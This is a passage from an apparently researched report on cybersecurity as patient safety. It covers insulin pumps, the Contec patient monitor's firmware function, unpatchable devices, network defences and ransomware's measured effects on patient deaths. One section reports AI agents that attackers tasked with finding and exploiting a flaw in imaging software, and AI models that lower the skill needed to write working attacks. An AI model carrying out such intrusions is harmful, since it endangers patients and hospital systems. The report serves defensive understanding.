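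The FDA told patients waiting for a new pump to keep the old one and its connected devices under their control, keep its serial number private, cancel any insulin dose they had not intended and watch their blood sugar closely. Close monitoring would help a patient catch an overdose early, but it would not necessarily reveal an attack, because people who use insulin often have low blood sugar for ordinary reasons. The absence of known victims in 2019 is therefore weaker evidence that no pump was attacked than it would be for a device that rarely fails.

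RAPS reports that the MiniMed 670G, the replacement Medtronic suggested to US patients, had better security controls. It also adjusts insulin automatically, using glucose readings from a sensor. Patients who switched were better protected against direct commands from a stranger, but they depended on those readings being genuine.

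## The Contec patient monitor and other devices that cannot easily be patched

When Medtronic could not fix its old insulin pumps, patients could switch to another model. A hospital that cannot fix its bedside monitors may have to keep using them. The Contec CMS8000, made by a Chinese company, shows a patient's heart tracing, blood oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate. Hospitals, clinics and patients at home use it in the United States and the European Union. On 30 January 2025, CISA and the FDA warned that its firmware contained a backdoor, by which the FDA means a hidden function that could let an outsider get around a device's security. (This is unrelated to the backdoors in poisoned models.)

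### What CISA found in the firmware

CISA investigated the monitor after an outside researcher reported a vulnerability in it and shared some odd network traffic. The agency's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes a function that switches on the monitor's network connection, even if someone has turned it off, and contacts a fixed internet address that belongs to a university. If the function finds a certain file there, it copies everything in the same folder over the monitor's own software. The monitor does not check who made the new files and keeps no record of what it replaced, so a hospital could not tell what software the monitor was running.

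The monitor also sends patient data to the same address after it starts up. CISA tested this on a simulated network with a fictional patient, a blood pressure cuff, an oxygen sensor and a heart monitor. The Contec monitor connected to the address immediately and streamed the patient's details and readings. It does not encrypt this data, so anyone on the network path could also read it.

Anyone who controlled that address, or could impersonate it on the hospital's network, might be able to replace the software that produces the numbers on the screen. The monitor could then show a blood oxygen level of 98% while the patient's actual level fell to 80%. According to Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, the security company's researchers staged such an attack at a conference in 2022, faking vital signs and disabling the monitor. The CMS8000 can also send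 its readings to other hospital systems, so false values could reach a model that predicts sepsis.

CISA saw the monitor try to reach the university's address but saw no communication between the two. Neither agency knew of any attack that used these flaws.

### Backdoor or bad design?

Claroty's researchers bought a monitor, read the firmware from its memory chip and concluded that the function was most likely an insecure design. Contec tells hospitals in its manual to set up a central computer that collects readings from many bedsides, and to give it the address that CISA found. If a hospital does this, the data should stay inside the building. But Contec chose a public internet address instead of one reserved for internal networks, so in a hospital without the central computer, the monitor tries to connect to the university.

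| Fact | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Contec and its resellers print the address in their manuals | Insecure design, because a spy would have little reason to publish it |
| A user has to start the update, from a menu or with a button during start-up | Insecure design, because an outsider could not start it from a distance |
| Claroty found no file server at the address | Insecure design, but only weakly, because one could have been there earlier or could appear later |
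| The function ignores the monitor's network settings and switches on a disabled connection | A deliberate backdoor, but only weakly, because a careless programmer might do this to make updates work |
| The monitor neither checks nor records the files it copies | Either |

In January, CISA considered the function very unlikely to be an update mechanism. Its revised advisory of 25 February, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, explains that the function starts when someone tries to update the device from the user menu, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier judgement. The advisory still classifies it as hidden functionality. It also now lists a similar function, reported by Claroty, that runs if someone presses a button at the right moment during start-up.

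The manual makes Claroty's explanation the more likely one. CISA's label is still defensible, because it depends on what users know, not what Contec intended. A hospital that reads the address in a manual does not learn that an update may overwrite the monitor's software without checking it. Proving intent would require evidence that the address had collected real patients' data or sent out altered files, and neither CISA nor Claroty has published any. SecurityWeek's *Contec Patient Monitors Not Malicious, but Still Pose Big Risk to Healthcare* therefore states its conclusion more firmly in the headline than Claroty's "most likely" supports.

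A hospital would have more to investigate if Contec had planted the function for spying. It would have to suspect every network the monitors had joined, and could hardly trust a repair from the same company. If the function was a design error, blocking the address and fixing the monitor would deal with most of the problem. Claroty wanted hospitals to act quickly in either case. The political concern has lasted longer than the technical dispute. Cotton (2026), a US senator, cited the monitor in a May letter to the FDA about the risks that Chinese-made devices pose to national security and public health.

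The monitor's most severe known flaw might let an attacker run their own software on the device remotely by sending it specially formed network messages. CISA rated this flaw 9.8 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for each of the update functions, and warned that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at the same time.

### A repair that removes the network

The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) told hospitals to stop using any affected monitor they relied on for remote monitoring. They could keep using the others if they unplugged the network cable, switched off any wireless connection and watched the readings at the bedside. The FDA had authorised only wired versions, but knew that some monitors might have wireless connections. It also told staff to check whether the numbers on the screen matched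 the patient's actual condition.

Contec's first two attempted fixes, in November and December 2024, did not remove the function. The second left the network connection off at start-up, but the function switched it back on. In July 2025, Contec released a patch that removes networking entirely. The patch has an advantage over unplugging the cable, which someone could plug back in. But a ward where nurses watch several patients from a central station still needs different monitors. The FDA warned patients and clinicians not to install the patch themselves because installation requires specialised expertise.

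### Why old weaknesses stay in use

Medical equipment lasts much longer than the support for its software. Health-ISAC, an organisation through which hospitals and health companies share warnings about cyberattacks, puts the life of medical equipment at 15 years. The figure comes from its bulletin about attacks on an old remote-login program, *Active Exploitations of an 11 Year Old Critical Telnetd Vulnerability* (2026). If a device's operating system is three years old at purchase and receives security updates for ten years in total, the hospital will use the device for eight years without them. The Los Angeles Times' *The Life-or-Death Stakes of Medical Device Cybersecurity* names unsupported operating systems as a critical weakness of older devices.

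Installing a newer operating system may not be possible, because the device's own software may not run on it. FedTech's *FDA Tightens Its Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) reports that many existing systems could not meet the FDA's stricter requirements without significant redesign.

It is also often unclear who should act. The FDA says that manufacturers, hospitals and other facilities must manage the risk together, but each controls only part of it. A hospital can unplug a Contec monitor but depends on Contec to patch the firmware, and Contec may not know where its monitors are because resellers put their own names on them. In some cases the manufacturer no longer exists. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) describes a wireless access point from a company that had closed, with an administrator password that nobody could change. It was not a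 medical device, but a hospital can face the same problem if a supplier goes out of business.

Clinical work gives hospitals another reason to relax their controls. In the interview *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026), Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven compares hospitals with banks. A bank can make customers confirm their identity twice or wait before raising a transfer limit, but a hospital cannot lock a doctor out of a record while a patient is dying. Ward computers therefore stay logged in for a whole shift. Hospitals also use "break-glass" access, which lets a clinician open a record immediately and leaves the check until afterwards. Shared sessions make that check less useful, because the log may record the computer but not the person using it. Staff tend to get around controls that slow them down, so Preuveneers recommends building security into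 the way they already work.

#### How many devices are affected

Good measurements of this exposure are scarce. Internet scans like the one Mirsky and colleagues used to count exposed medical image archives cannot find equipment on a hospital's internal network. A March 2026 survey of 551 people by RunSafe Security, which sells software protection for devices, gives a rough idea. *RunSafe Security Releases 2026 Medical Device Cybersecurity Index* (Cox, 2026) reports that 28% of organisations used devices past the end of support and 44% used devices with known, unpatched flaws.

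TechTarget's *Medical device security improves, but cyberattacks remain pervasive* instead reports that the 44% were running *unsupported* devices with known flaws, which cannot be right if only 28% ran unsupported devices. Both figures are percentages of organisations, not devices, so a hospital with one old pump counts the same as a hospital with a thousand. The respondents were involved in buying equipment and may not have known the state of every device. RunSafe also benefits commercially if the problem looks large.

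### Protecting a device from the outside

If a hospital cannot change a device, it can change what the device is able to reach and how much staff depend on it.

The hospital first needs a list of its devices, with each one's model, software version, location and network connections. For the Contec monitor, the list would also have to include the Epsimed MN-120, the same product under another name. A software bill of materials, the manufacturer's list of a product's software components, helps a hospital find devices that contain a component with a known flaw, but it would not necessarily reveal a fixed address in the manufacturer's own code. Health-ISAC warns that many "black box" devices may be vulnerable without appearing so.

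**Network segmentation** divides the hospital's network so that a compromised machine cannot reach the rest. CISA advises putting medical devices on a separate part of the network with few privileges. A firewall might let a monitor exchange data with the ward's central station and block everything else, including the university's address. The separation matters because most of the machines an intruder could start from are ordinary computers. Phil Englert of Health-ISAC told FedTech that medical devices make up only 5% to 11% of the machines on a health network.

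Segmentation has to leave open the connections a monitor needs to be useful, so an attacker who takes over the central station can still reach every monitor that reports to it. An attacker who gets into a segment containing all of a hospital's Contec monitors could use the 9.8-rated flaw on all of them. Smaller segments limit the damage but give the hospital more firewall rules to maintain, and a wrong rule can stop a reading from reaching a nurse.

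Unusual network traffic is easier to spot on medical devices than on office computers because medical devices usually contact the same few machines. Such traffic helped expose the Contec function. However, software that learns what is normal by watching each device might have missed it, because a monitor that had contacted the university's address since it arrived would look normal. A fixed list of permitted destinations avoids that mistake. Neither method would catch a false heart rate sent to the right computer in the right format. Someone also has to respond to the alerts, and cannot safely disconnect a monitor until a nurse is watching the patient.

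Staff can fall back on manual checks, such as counting a pulse or using a separate blood pressure cuff, which the compromised device cannot alter. But these checks take time, and occasional readings cannot replace continuous monitoring. If a nurse visits every 30 minutes, a patient who gets worse just after a visit may wait nearly half an hour for help unless a bedside alarm sounds and somebody hears it. Manual checks therefore work best for a few devices over a short time, and a hospital has to practise them before an outage.

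### What changes when AI finds the flaws

The effort it takes to find flaws in old devices has partly protected them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws largely by itself. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In May, Health-ISAC and the medical-testing company Quest Diagnostics published a white paper on what such models could mean for health care. They warned that people with little security training had used Mythos Preview to produce working attacks overnight, according to *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks* in Becker's Hospital Review.

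The white paper compares Mythos with Cobalt Strike, a tool for testing a network's defences by simulating a break-in. TechTarget's *Health-ISAC* explains that criminals have misused Cobalt Strike since 2012, and that Health-ISAC, Microsoft and the tool's owner made real progress against them only in 2023. Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026) predicted that Chinese firms would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months and that unregulated tools for finding flaws would spread online by mid-to-late 2026. The tests TechTarget describes involved a general operating system and a simulated company network, not medical devices.

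#### The evidence since May

Two reports from November 2026 make the forecast more credible, though neither involved an attack on a bedside device. In the first, Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company Forescout used generally available Claude models to examine ten versions of the software that lets devices communicate over a network. Manufacturers use some of these versions in medical products. The researchers confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them previously unknown. The models cost about $1,200 to $2,300 to run, or roughly $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw.

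That price excludes the cost of building the system and the researchers' time. After 10 hours of automated analysis, they spent about 80 hours checking the results and confirmed fewer than a third of the 312 suspected flaws. The system found only 33 of the 82 known flaws used for comparison. Automated inspection cost about six times as much when the team had only the compiled software without the source code, as outsiders examining a medical device often do. Even so, the team had spent about nine months on manual code analysis in an earlier project. Siemens has confirmed that some of its building controllers are affected, but other manufacturers are still investigating, so the number of affected medical products is not yet known.

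The second report, The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), describes a real attack in September on MONAI Label, a server that researchers use to label scans and train imaging models. Amazon's investigators found that the attackers had chosen the targets and the goal and left the methods to AI agents. The agents discovered a previously unknown flaw and could write files to a university's server in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they took full control of it. Amazon linked the attackers to China with moderate confidence.

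MONAI Label is a research tool, but someone who controls a server running it might be able to alter the scans or labels used to train a future diagnostic model. The Hacker News does not mention any such tampering. MONAI Label's developers corrected the source code on 19 October, but a month later users still had no corrected version to install.

#### Slow patches and no patches

Faster discovery affects a slowly patched device differently from one that nobody will ever patch. Suppose attackers need 60 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack. A hospital that installs the fix after 45 days is safe from that attack. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the same hospital is exposed for 43 days. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports that many companies take weeks or months to install fixes.

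Now suppose a device has no fix and will be used for five more years. The same change lengthens its exposure from 1,765 days to 1,823, an increase of only about 3%. The device becomes more dangerous mainly because AI can find more flaws in it and more people can exploit them. Faster patching doesn't help when there is no patch, so the hospital has to isolate or replace the device.

In Health-ISAC's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes*, the organisation's chief executive, Denise Anderson, advises hospitals to patch faster, plan how to take devices offline for updates and move away from old systems where they can. Faster patching is also risky, because a manufacturer that rushes out an update has less time to find faults like those in a few of St. Jude's earlier pacemaker updates, which made the device fail completely.

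#### What defenders gain

Glynn Stanton, who runs IT and security at Yale New Haven Health, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* that developers can use the same models to find flaws before they sell a product. But he expects an arms race and notes that some old hospital systems will never receive a patch. According to *Health systems said to welcome Anthropic cybersecurity collaboration* (2026), a blog's repost of a Becker's report, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, including some in health care. Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats* reports that Anthropic has also let members share their findings with outsiders, which could help hospitals without access to the model.

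Forescout reported 54 of the new flaws from its experiment to the software's developers and maintainers, and several projects have issued fixes. But a manufacturer still has to put each fix into its own product, test it and get it to hospitals. Meanwhile, anyone can compare the old and corrected code to locate the flaw, which will remain in devices that never receive the fix.

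## Ransomware in hospitals and what it does to patients

Ransomware can harm patients without affecting any medical device, because it locks the records, laboratory systems and scan archives that staff rely on. An attack on one supplier can disrupt several hospitals at once. On 3 June 2024, the criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that handled blood tests, transfusions and other laboratory work for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London.

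### How the loss of blood tests spread

After a ransomware attack, hospitals could no longer do blood tests at their normal speed, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS*. A slow laboratory affects most of a hospital, because doctors use blood tests to diagnose emergencies, set drug doses and decide whether a patient is fit for surgery. Hospitals also test a patient's blood type before a transfusion, so the National Health Service (NHS) asked for more type O blood, which hospitals can use when they do not know the patient's type. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, describes a national blood shortage that delayed life-saving operations.

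Jersey Evening Post's *Thousands of hospital appointments and procedures postponed after cyber attack* (2024) reports that laboratory services were at 54% of their earlier capacity a month after the attack, although urgent and emergency care had stayed open. The table shows how much planned care was postponed by the two worst-affected NHS trusts, which are organisations that run one or more hospitals. The final totals come from NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024).

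| Period in 2024 | Outpatient appointments postponed | Planned procedures postponed |
|---|---|---|
| 10–16 June | 1,294 | 320 (first count) |
| 24–30 June | 1,517 | 136 |
| 29 July–4 August | 578 | 20 |
| 12–18 August | 29 | 3 |
| 16–22 September | 6 | 5 |
| Total from 3 June to 22 September | 10,152 | 1,710 |

Procedures recovered sooner than appointments. Of all the postponements the trusts eventually made, 81% of those for procedures had occurred by the end of June, but only 48% of those for appointments. Healthcare Management's *NHS England London gives update on cyber attack* reports that Synnovis rebuilt its core computer systems and resumed testing for family doctors in three boroughs on 15 August, and by then postponements had almost stopped.

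NHS England warned that it had not validated these figures. It later revised the second week's count of 320 procedures, and the running totals suggest that it removed 84. The figures are also a poor measure of how much patients suffered, because a postponed appointment might be a routine check or an urgent treatment. Digital Health's *Thousands of appointments postponed since Synnovis cyber attack* (2024) reports that the original 320 included 111 cancer treatments, and that the trusts had to divert 46 organs to other trusts. Other patients may have received those organs, so the diversions did not necessarily reduce the total number of transplants.

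BOOM's *UK Hospital Cyberattack Leads To Patient Death And Major Service Disruption* reports that the Health Service Journal, a British trade publication, counted nearly 600 patient-care incidents linked to the attack, 170 of which harmed patients.

### One death with several causes

In June 2025, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its safety investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result due to the attack (statement reproduced by Patient Safety Learning, 2025). The trust did not publish the other factors, the length of the wait or the patient's illness.

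heise online's *England* calls the death "directly attributable" to the delay, which goes further than the trust did. A contributing factor makes a death more likely or removes a chance to prevent it. The patient might still have died with a prompt result, and outsiders can't judge how likely that was without the details.

Prosecutors in Germany had faced the same problem in 2020. Ransomware had disrupted the university hospital in Düsseldorf, and a woman who needed emergency care died after an ambulance took her to a hospital further away. News reports attributed her death to the attack, but prosecutors did not establish that it was the cause. The two cases involved different standards, because a criminal case has to show that the attack made the difference between life and death, whereas a hospital's safety review looks for anything that contributed. A US lawsuit over a baby's death during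 a ransomware attack also left the question of cause unresolved, and Straw and colleagues report that it ended in a settlement.

Evidence can also disappear before anyone looks for it. Hospital staff normally report incidents through a computer system, which the attack may have disabled. Straw and colleagues also found online posts by staff who said they had been discouraged from reporting problems. *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity* (Straw, Brass and colleagues, 2024) includes a participant's account of the unexpected death of a 35-year-old woman with diabetes. The clinician asked the coroner whether her insulin pump might have contributed, but her husband had already thrown it away. Nobody alleged an attack, but without the pump no one could rule out a fault or tampering.

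### A short outage in 2017

The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 NHS hospitals in May 2017, locking office computers and putting scanners and other equipment out of use. Hospitals diverted ambulances, cancelled operations and delayed cancer care, but the attack was over in less than a day and recovery was fairly quick.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared the week of the attack with a normal baseline. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, including 4% fewer emergency patients. Total activity across all trusts did not change significantly, however, which suggests that other hospitals took some of the displaced patients. The researchers found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, but they could have missed patients who died on a ward or weeks later after a delayed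 operation.

Another NHS study seems to contradict this. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* reports that hospitals affected by WannaCry scored about 7 points higher on a standardised mortality index for 2017. On the usual scale, 100 means a hospital had as many deaths as expected. For one week of disruption to raise the whole year's index by 7 points, deaths that week would have had to reach nearly five times the normal number. The affected hospitals more likely differed in other ways, such as having less money for both staff and computers.

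### Deaths among patients already in hospital

Researchers can check whether more patients die during ransomware attacks than would otherwise be expected, even though it may be impossible to know whether a particular patient would have lived without the attack. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) did this by combining a database of ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 with hospital bills from Medicare, the US government's insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. An earlier version of the study, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals.

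The researchers focused on patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack. Neither these patients nor their doctors could have chosen the hospital with the attack in mind. Simply comparing death rates before and during an attack would be misleading, because an attacked hospital turns away ambulances and admits different patients.

Those patients were still not typical. Someone who stays for three weeks is more likely to be in hospital on any given date than someone who stays for two days, and is usually sicker. Even at hospitals that nobody had attacked, patients still in hospital on the chosen date were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die there than patients who had been admitted in the previous five weeks and had already left or died. The researchers dealt with this by using a method called difference-in-differences:

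1. At each attacked hospital, compare the death rate of patients still there when the attack began with that of patients whose stay had already ended.
2. Make the same comparison, for the same dates, at hospitals that were not under attack.
3. Subtract the second difference from the first.

Suppose that 3.7% of patients whose stay ended before the attack died in hospital, at both the attacked hospitals and the comparison hospitals. Suppose also that among patients still in hospital on the date of the attack, 6.5% died at the comparison hospitals and 7.8% at the attacked ones. The death rate is then higher in the second group of patients by 2.8 percentage points at the comparison hospitals and 4.1 points at the attacked ones, so the attack accounts for the extra 1.3 points.

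The researchers used two sets of comparison hospitals: similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state, and hospitals that attackers hit at least five weeks later. They also adjusted for patients' age, illnesses and treatment. The table converts their results, from the Neprash and colleagues appendix, into deaths per 1,000 admissions. The last column gives approximate 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors.

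| Comparison hospitals | Baseline deaths per 1,000 | Extra deaths per 1,000 | Relative rise | Range for extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals in the same state | 37.4 | 12.7 | 34% | 4 to 21 |
| Hospitals attacked later | 36.4 | 14.0 | 38% | 5 to 23 |

For every 1,000 Medicare patients who were in the hospital when ransomware struck, about 13 or 14 more died there than would have otherwise. This figure does not apply to everyone admitted that year.

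The relative rise of 34–38% may overstate how much the attack increased the risk of death for patients who were in hospital when it began. In the earlier version of the study, the baseline was the death rate of patients whose stay had ended before the attack. The patients still in hospital were sicker, and about 6.5% of them would have died anyway. If the published version uses the same baseline, their risk rose by roughly a fifth. The number of extra deaths per 1,000 patients is the same with either baseline.

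Straw and colleagues report that the study estimated a total of 69 to 76 Medicare deaths from ransomware attacks over the six years, or about one a month. Dividing those totals by the extra deaths per 1,000 gives about 5,400 exposed patients. The study did not cover patients with other insurance, so the true toll would be higher if ransomware had the same effect on them.

### How far to trust the estimate

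About 70 extra deaths is a small number to base a conclusion on, and the wide ranges in the table reflect this. A few large attacks also account for many of the patients. When Neprash and colleagues left out two attacks that had each hit several hospitals, the estimates fell only slightly, to 11.5 and 12.6 extra deaths per 1,000, but they became less certain, and the range for the first now just included zero.

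The estimate also depends on the choice of comparison hospitals. In the earlier version, McGlave and colleagues compared attacked hospitals with a broader group from the same state and found 7.7 extra deaths per 1,000, with a 7% probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance. The published version used a more closely matched group and found a clearer effect of 12.7 per 1,000. Closer matching is a good reason to change the estimate, but it changed too much to be quoted as precise.

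Differences between the attacked hospitals and others are another possible source of error. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that the attacked hospitals had average annual revenue of $361 million, compared with $222 million at other hospitals. A fixed difference like this cancels out in the subtraction. It would distort the result only if larger hospitals were also getting worse for some other reason at the time of the attacks. This is less likely because the researchers found that admissions, revenue and death rates in the week before an attack did not predict when it would come.

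Changes in who is admitted complicate the estimates more for patients who arrive after an attack has begun. In the first week, the share of inpatients at attacked hospitals who had a heart attack, stroke or sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) fell by 1.7 percentage points. McGlave and colleagues estimated 4.3 to 5.4 extra deaths per 1,000 patients admitted that week, but they consider this result harder to interpret because hospitals may have sent the most urgent cases elsewhere.

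Lost records could also create a false effect. If doctors working on paper recorded fewer illnesses, their patients would look healthier than they were, and adjusting for patients' characteristics would overstate the extra deaths. Without that adjustment, the estimate was still 11.8 extra deaths per 1,000, close to the adjusted 12.7, so missing diagnoses cannot explain most of the increase. Bills that never reached Medicare would be harder to deal with, because those patients would be missing from the data altogether.

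Puzzlingly, McGlave and colleagues found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. The attacks may have brought forward the deaths of people who would have died within weeks, or outages may have delayed transfers to hospices and nursing homes, so that some patients died in hospital instead of elsewhere. The effect might also be real but too small to detect among all the deaths in the following month. If either of the first two explanations is right, the hospital figures overstate the loss of life.

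Several findings still suggest the effect is real. The increase was larger in the 31 attacks for which news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, at 12.8 to 18.7 extra deaths per 1,000 in the earlier version. For Black patients it was about 22 per 1,000. The researchers also found that revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week. Lost imaging is a plausible mechanism, because doctors who cannot get a scan may miss a bleed or a blocked artery.

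### What happens at the hospital next door

Patient numbers at an attacked hospital fall by 17–24% during the first week and recover within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). McGlave and colleagues found almost no fall in emergency visits across the surrounding region, so nearby hospitals must have taken most of the patients who were turned away.

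*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attack on some hospitals affected others nearby. On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit four hospitals in San Diego that handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. The researchers studied two emergency departments run by their own university, comparing the four weeks of disruption with the four weeks before and after.

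| Measure at the two unattacked departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment area | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time from arrival to CT scan in suspected stroke | 19 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |

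The departments saw 15% more patients a day during the attack than before it, but only 5% more than after it, so something else, such as the season or changes in infectious disease, may have caused part of the increase. The evidence on ambulances is stronger, because arrivals during the attack were 23% higher than afterwards.

Stroke patients did not wait longer for a scan, even though there were twice as many of them. Staff seem to have protected the most urgent care while other patients waited or gave up waiting. Dameff and colleagues did not measure deaths, and they had no data from the region's other large health systems.

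Pham and colleagues found a much more serious effect in a study of cardiac arrests. According to Straw and colleagues' summary, the share of patients who survived an arrest outside hospital with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals next to an attacked one. Such a large fall deserves attention, but the percentage could depend on very few people because cardiac arrests are rare. For example, one such survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%, and three would give about 14%.

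Neprash and colleagues found no clear increase in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. They estimated 1.3 extra deaths per 1,000 at hospitals in the same region, with a range from slightly below zero to about 4. This is compatible with the study of cardiac arrests, because a crowded emergency department may have little effect on a patient already on a ward, whereas someone whose heart has stopped needs help within minutes.

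The distance to another hospital also matters. Straw and colleagues cite research in which attacked rural hospitals were four to seven times further from the nearest unattacked hospital than attacked urban ones were. Many rural areas don't have several large hospitals to share the extra patients, as San Diego did. In 2026, Neprash began a new study of rural hospitals and hospitals serving poorer patients, according to *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026).

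### Confirmation and contrary evidence

Findings since then have been more consistent on disruption than on deaths. Abouk and Powell, whose work Straw and colleagues review, also found that emergency visits fell at attacked hospitals and rose at nearby ones. Zhao and colleagues compared years with and without a ransomware attack and found no difference in deaths, length of stay or the severity of injuries.

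Annual figures are a poor way to detect harm from a short outage. If deaths rose by 34% for four weeks and then returned to normal, the annual total would rise by only about 2.6%, which one hospital could easily mistake for chance. Straw and colleagues suggest that such broad measures miss much of the harm. That is plausible, but the null result is also consistent with an attack that killed nobody, so it is not itself evidence of hidden harm.

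Their own review shows the variety of harm better than its frequency. It identifies 132 kinds of harm or risk in the published studies and another 184 in posts on Reddit, a discussion website. The studies include some useful measurements:

- Visits to one cancer centre for drug infusions initially fell by 63%.
- Pressure ulcers among patients with hip fractures rose from 2.1% before an attack to 3.1% afterwards.
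- In New Zealand, the number of patients who had waited four months for planned surgery rose by 25%.

The Reddit posts also describe deaths, including one that the poster blamed on being unable to reach a doctor. The researchers checked that the posts were relevant but not that the events had happened, so the posts are leads for investigators. Most published studies describe single attacks. Hospitals that suffered badly may be more likely to write about it, while hospitals whose reporting systems were disabled may undercount what went wrong. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

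### The attack on Stryker

An attack on a medical supplier can also delay surgery. On 11 March 2026, Stryker, an American maker of surgical equipment and implants, announced that a cyberattack had disrupted its Microsoft systems worldwide. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reports that a pro-Iranian group called Handala claimed responsibility, but neither the company nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed the claim at the time.

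The attack was apparently intended to destroy data, with no ransom involved. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) reported no sign of ransomware or other malicious software. Experts quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Cyberattack on Stryker Highlights Geopolitical Tensions and Security Risks* thought the attackers had probably caused the damage by misusing Intune, a Microsoft tool that companies use to manage their computers and phones. Intune's function for erasing lost laptops can also be used to erase thousands of working ones.

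Stryker's medical devices appear to have been unaffected by the attack. The company said that its LIFEPAK devices ran independently of its network and that its Mako system for joint surgery was not a connected device. Lifenet, which ambulance crews use to send patient data to hospitals, may have been an exception. Healthcare Innovation cited a CNN report that the attack had apparently disrupted it.

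The Stryker attack affected hospitals mainly by disrupting deliveries. Bloomberg's *Stryker Shipping Still Down in Attack Claimed by Pro-Iran Group* (2026) reported that ordering and shipping were still offline the next day. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association said he knew of no direct disruption to US hospitals (Awesome Capital, *Stryker cyberattack mainly hit ordering*, 2026). A week after the attack, however, a Stryker spokesperson confirmed that some operations had been rescheduled because the company could not deliver items made for individual patients, according to Reuters' *Stryker cyberattack delays surgeries for some patients, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

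Both statements can be true, since a hospital's own computers can work while a patient waits for an implant. DistilINFO reports that Stryker later told investors that many surgeries had gone ahead almost normally and that hospitals would do the postponed ones over the next three quarters. *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (Whooley, 2026) reports that the company had restored its operations by 10 April. The attack delayed some care, but none of these reports gives the number of delayed patients or describes an injury or death, and there is no evidence so far that it caused lasting harm.

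### Missing data and false data

The delayed blood test in London, the diverted ambulances in San Diego and the missing implants were all failures of availability, meaning that people could not use the systems. None of these cases shows that an attacker injured a patient by changing a medical model's prediction.

A ransomware outage can put wrong information into patient care. Straw and colleagues describe clinicians who reconstructed chemotherapy doses from memory and laboratories that received specimens with the wrong names. These errors happened because staff had to replace computer systems with memory and paper, not because an attacker chose them. Stolen data can also do harm. In Finland, a hacker took psychotherapy records and blackmailed the patients, which contributed to one suicide.

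Staff facing an attack may not know whether their remaining data are genuine. Straw, Brass and colleagues organised a workshop that included a fictional case in which patient records were unavailable, the imaging system was compromised, and nobody knew whether the scans were accurate.

Researchers would also have more trouble measuring deaths from altered predictions than deaths from ransomware. Neprash and colleagues could compare patients because each ransomware attack had a discovery date and a list of affected hospitals. If someone quietly changed a model's predictions, researchers might not know when to begin the comparison or which patients to study.

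## The argument that cybersecurity is patient safety, and the rules built on it

Doctors, regulators and security specialists increasingly argue that hospitals should treat cybersecurity as part of patient safety, the work of preventing medical care from harming patients. The argument has four steps:

1. Safe care depends on data and equipment that are correct and available when staff need them.
2. Attackers can corrupt the data and equipment or put them out of use.
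3. This harms patients, and hospitals and manufacturers could prevent much of the harm.
4. They should therefore treat security like infection control and medication safety. They should design for it, train for it, report failures and pay for it.

There is good evidence that attackers can shut systems down and that patients suffer when they do. The evidence that attackers can corrupt a diagnostic model's predictions comes from laboratories. The claim that the harm is preventable is the least certain. Some of it surely is, because many attacks exploit known weaknesses such as default passwords and missing updates. But the studies of deaths during ransomware attacks measured the effects of the attacks, so a hospital cannot use them to estimate how many lives a particular control would save.

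### Who makes the argument

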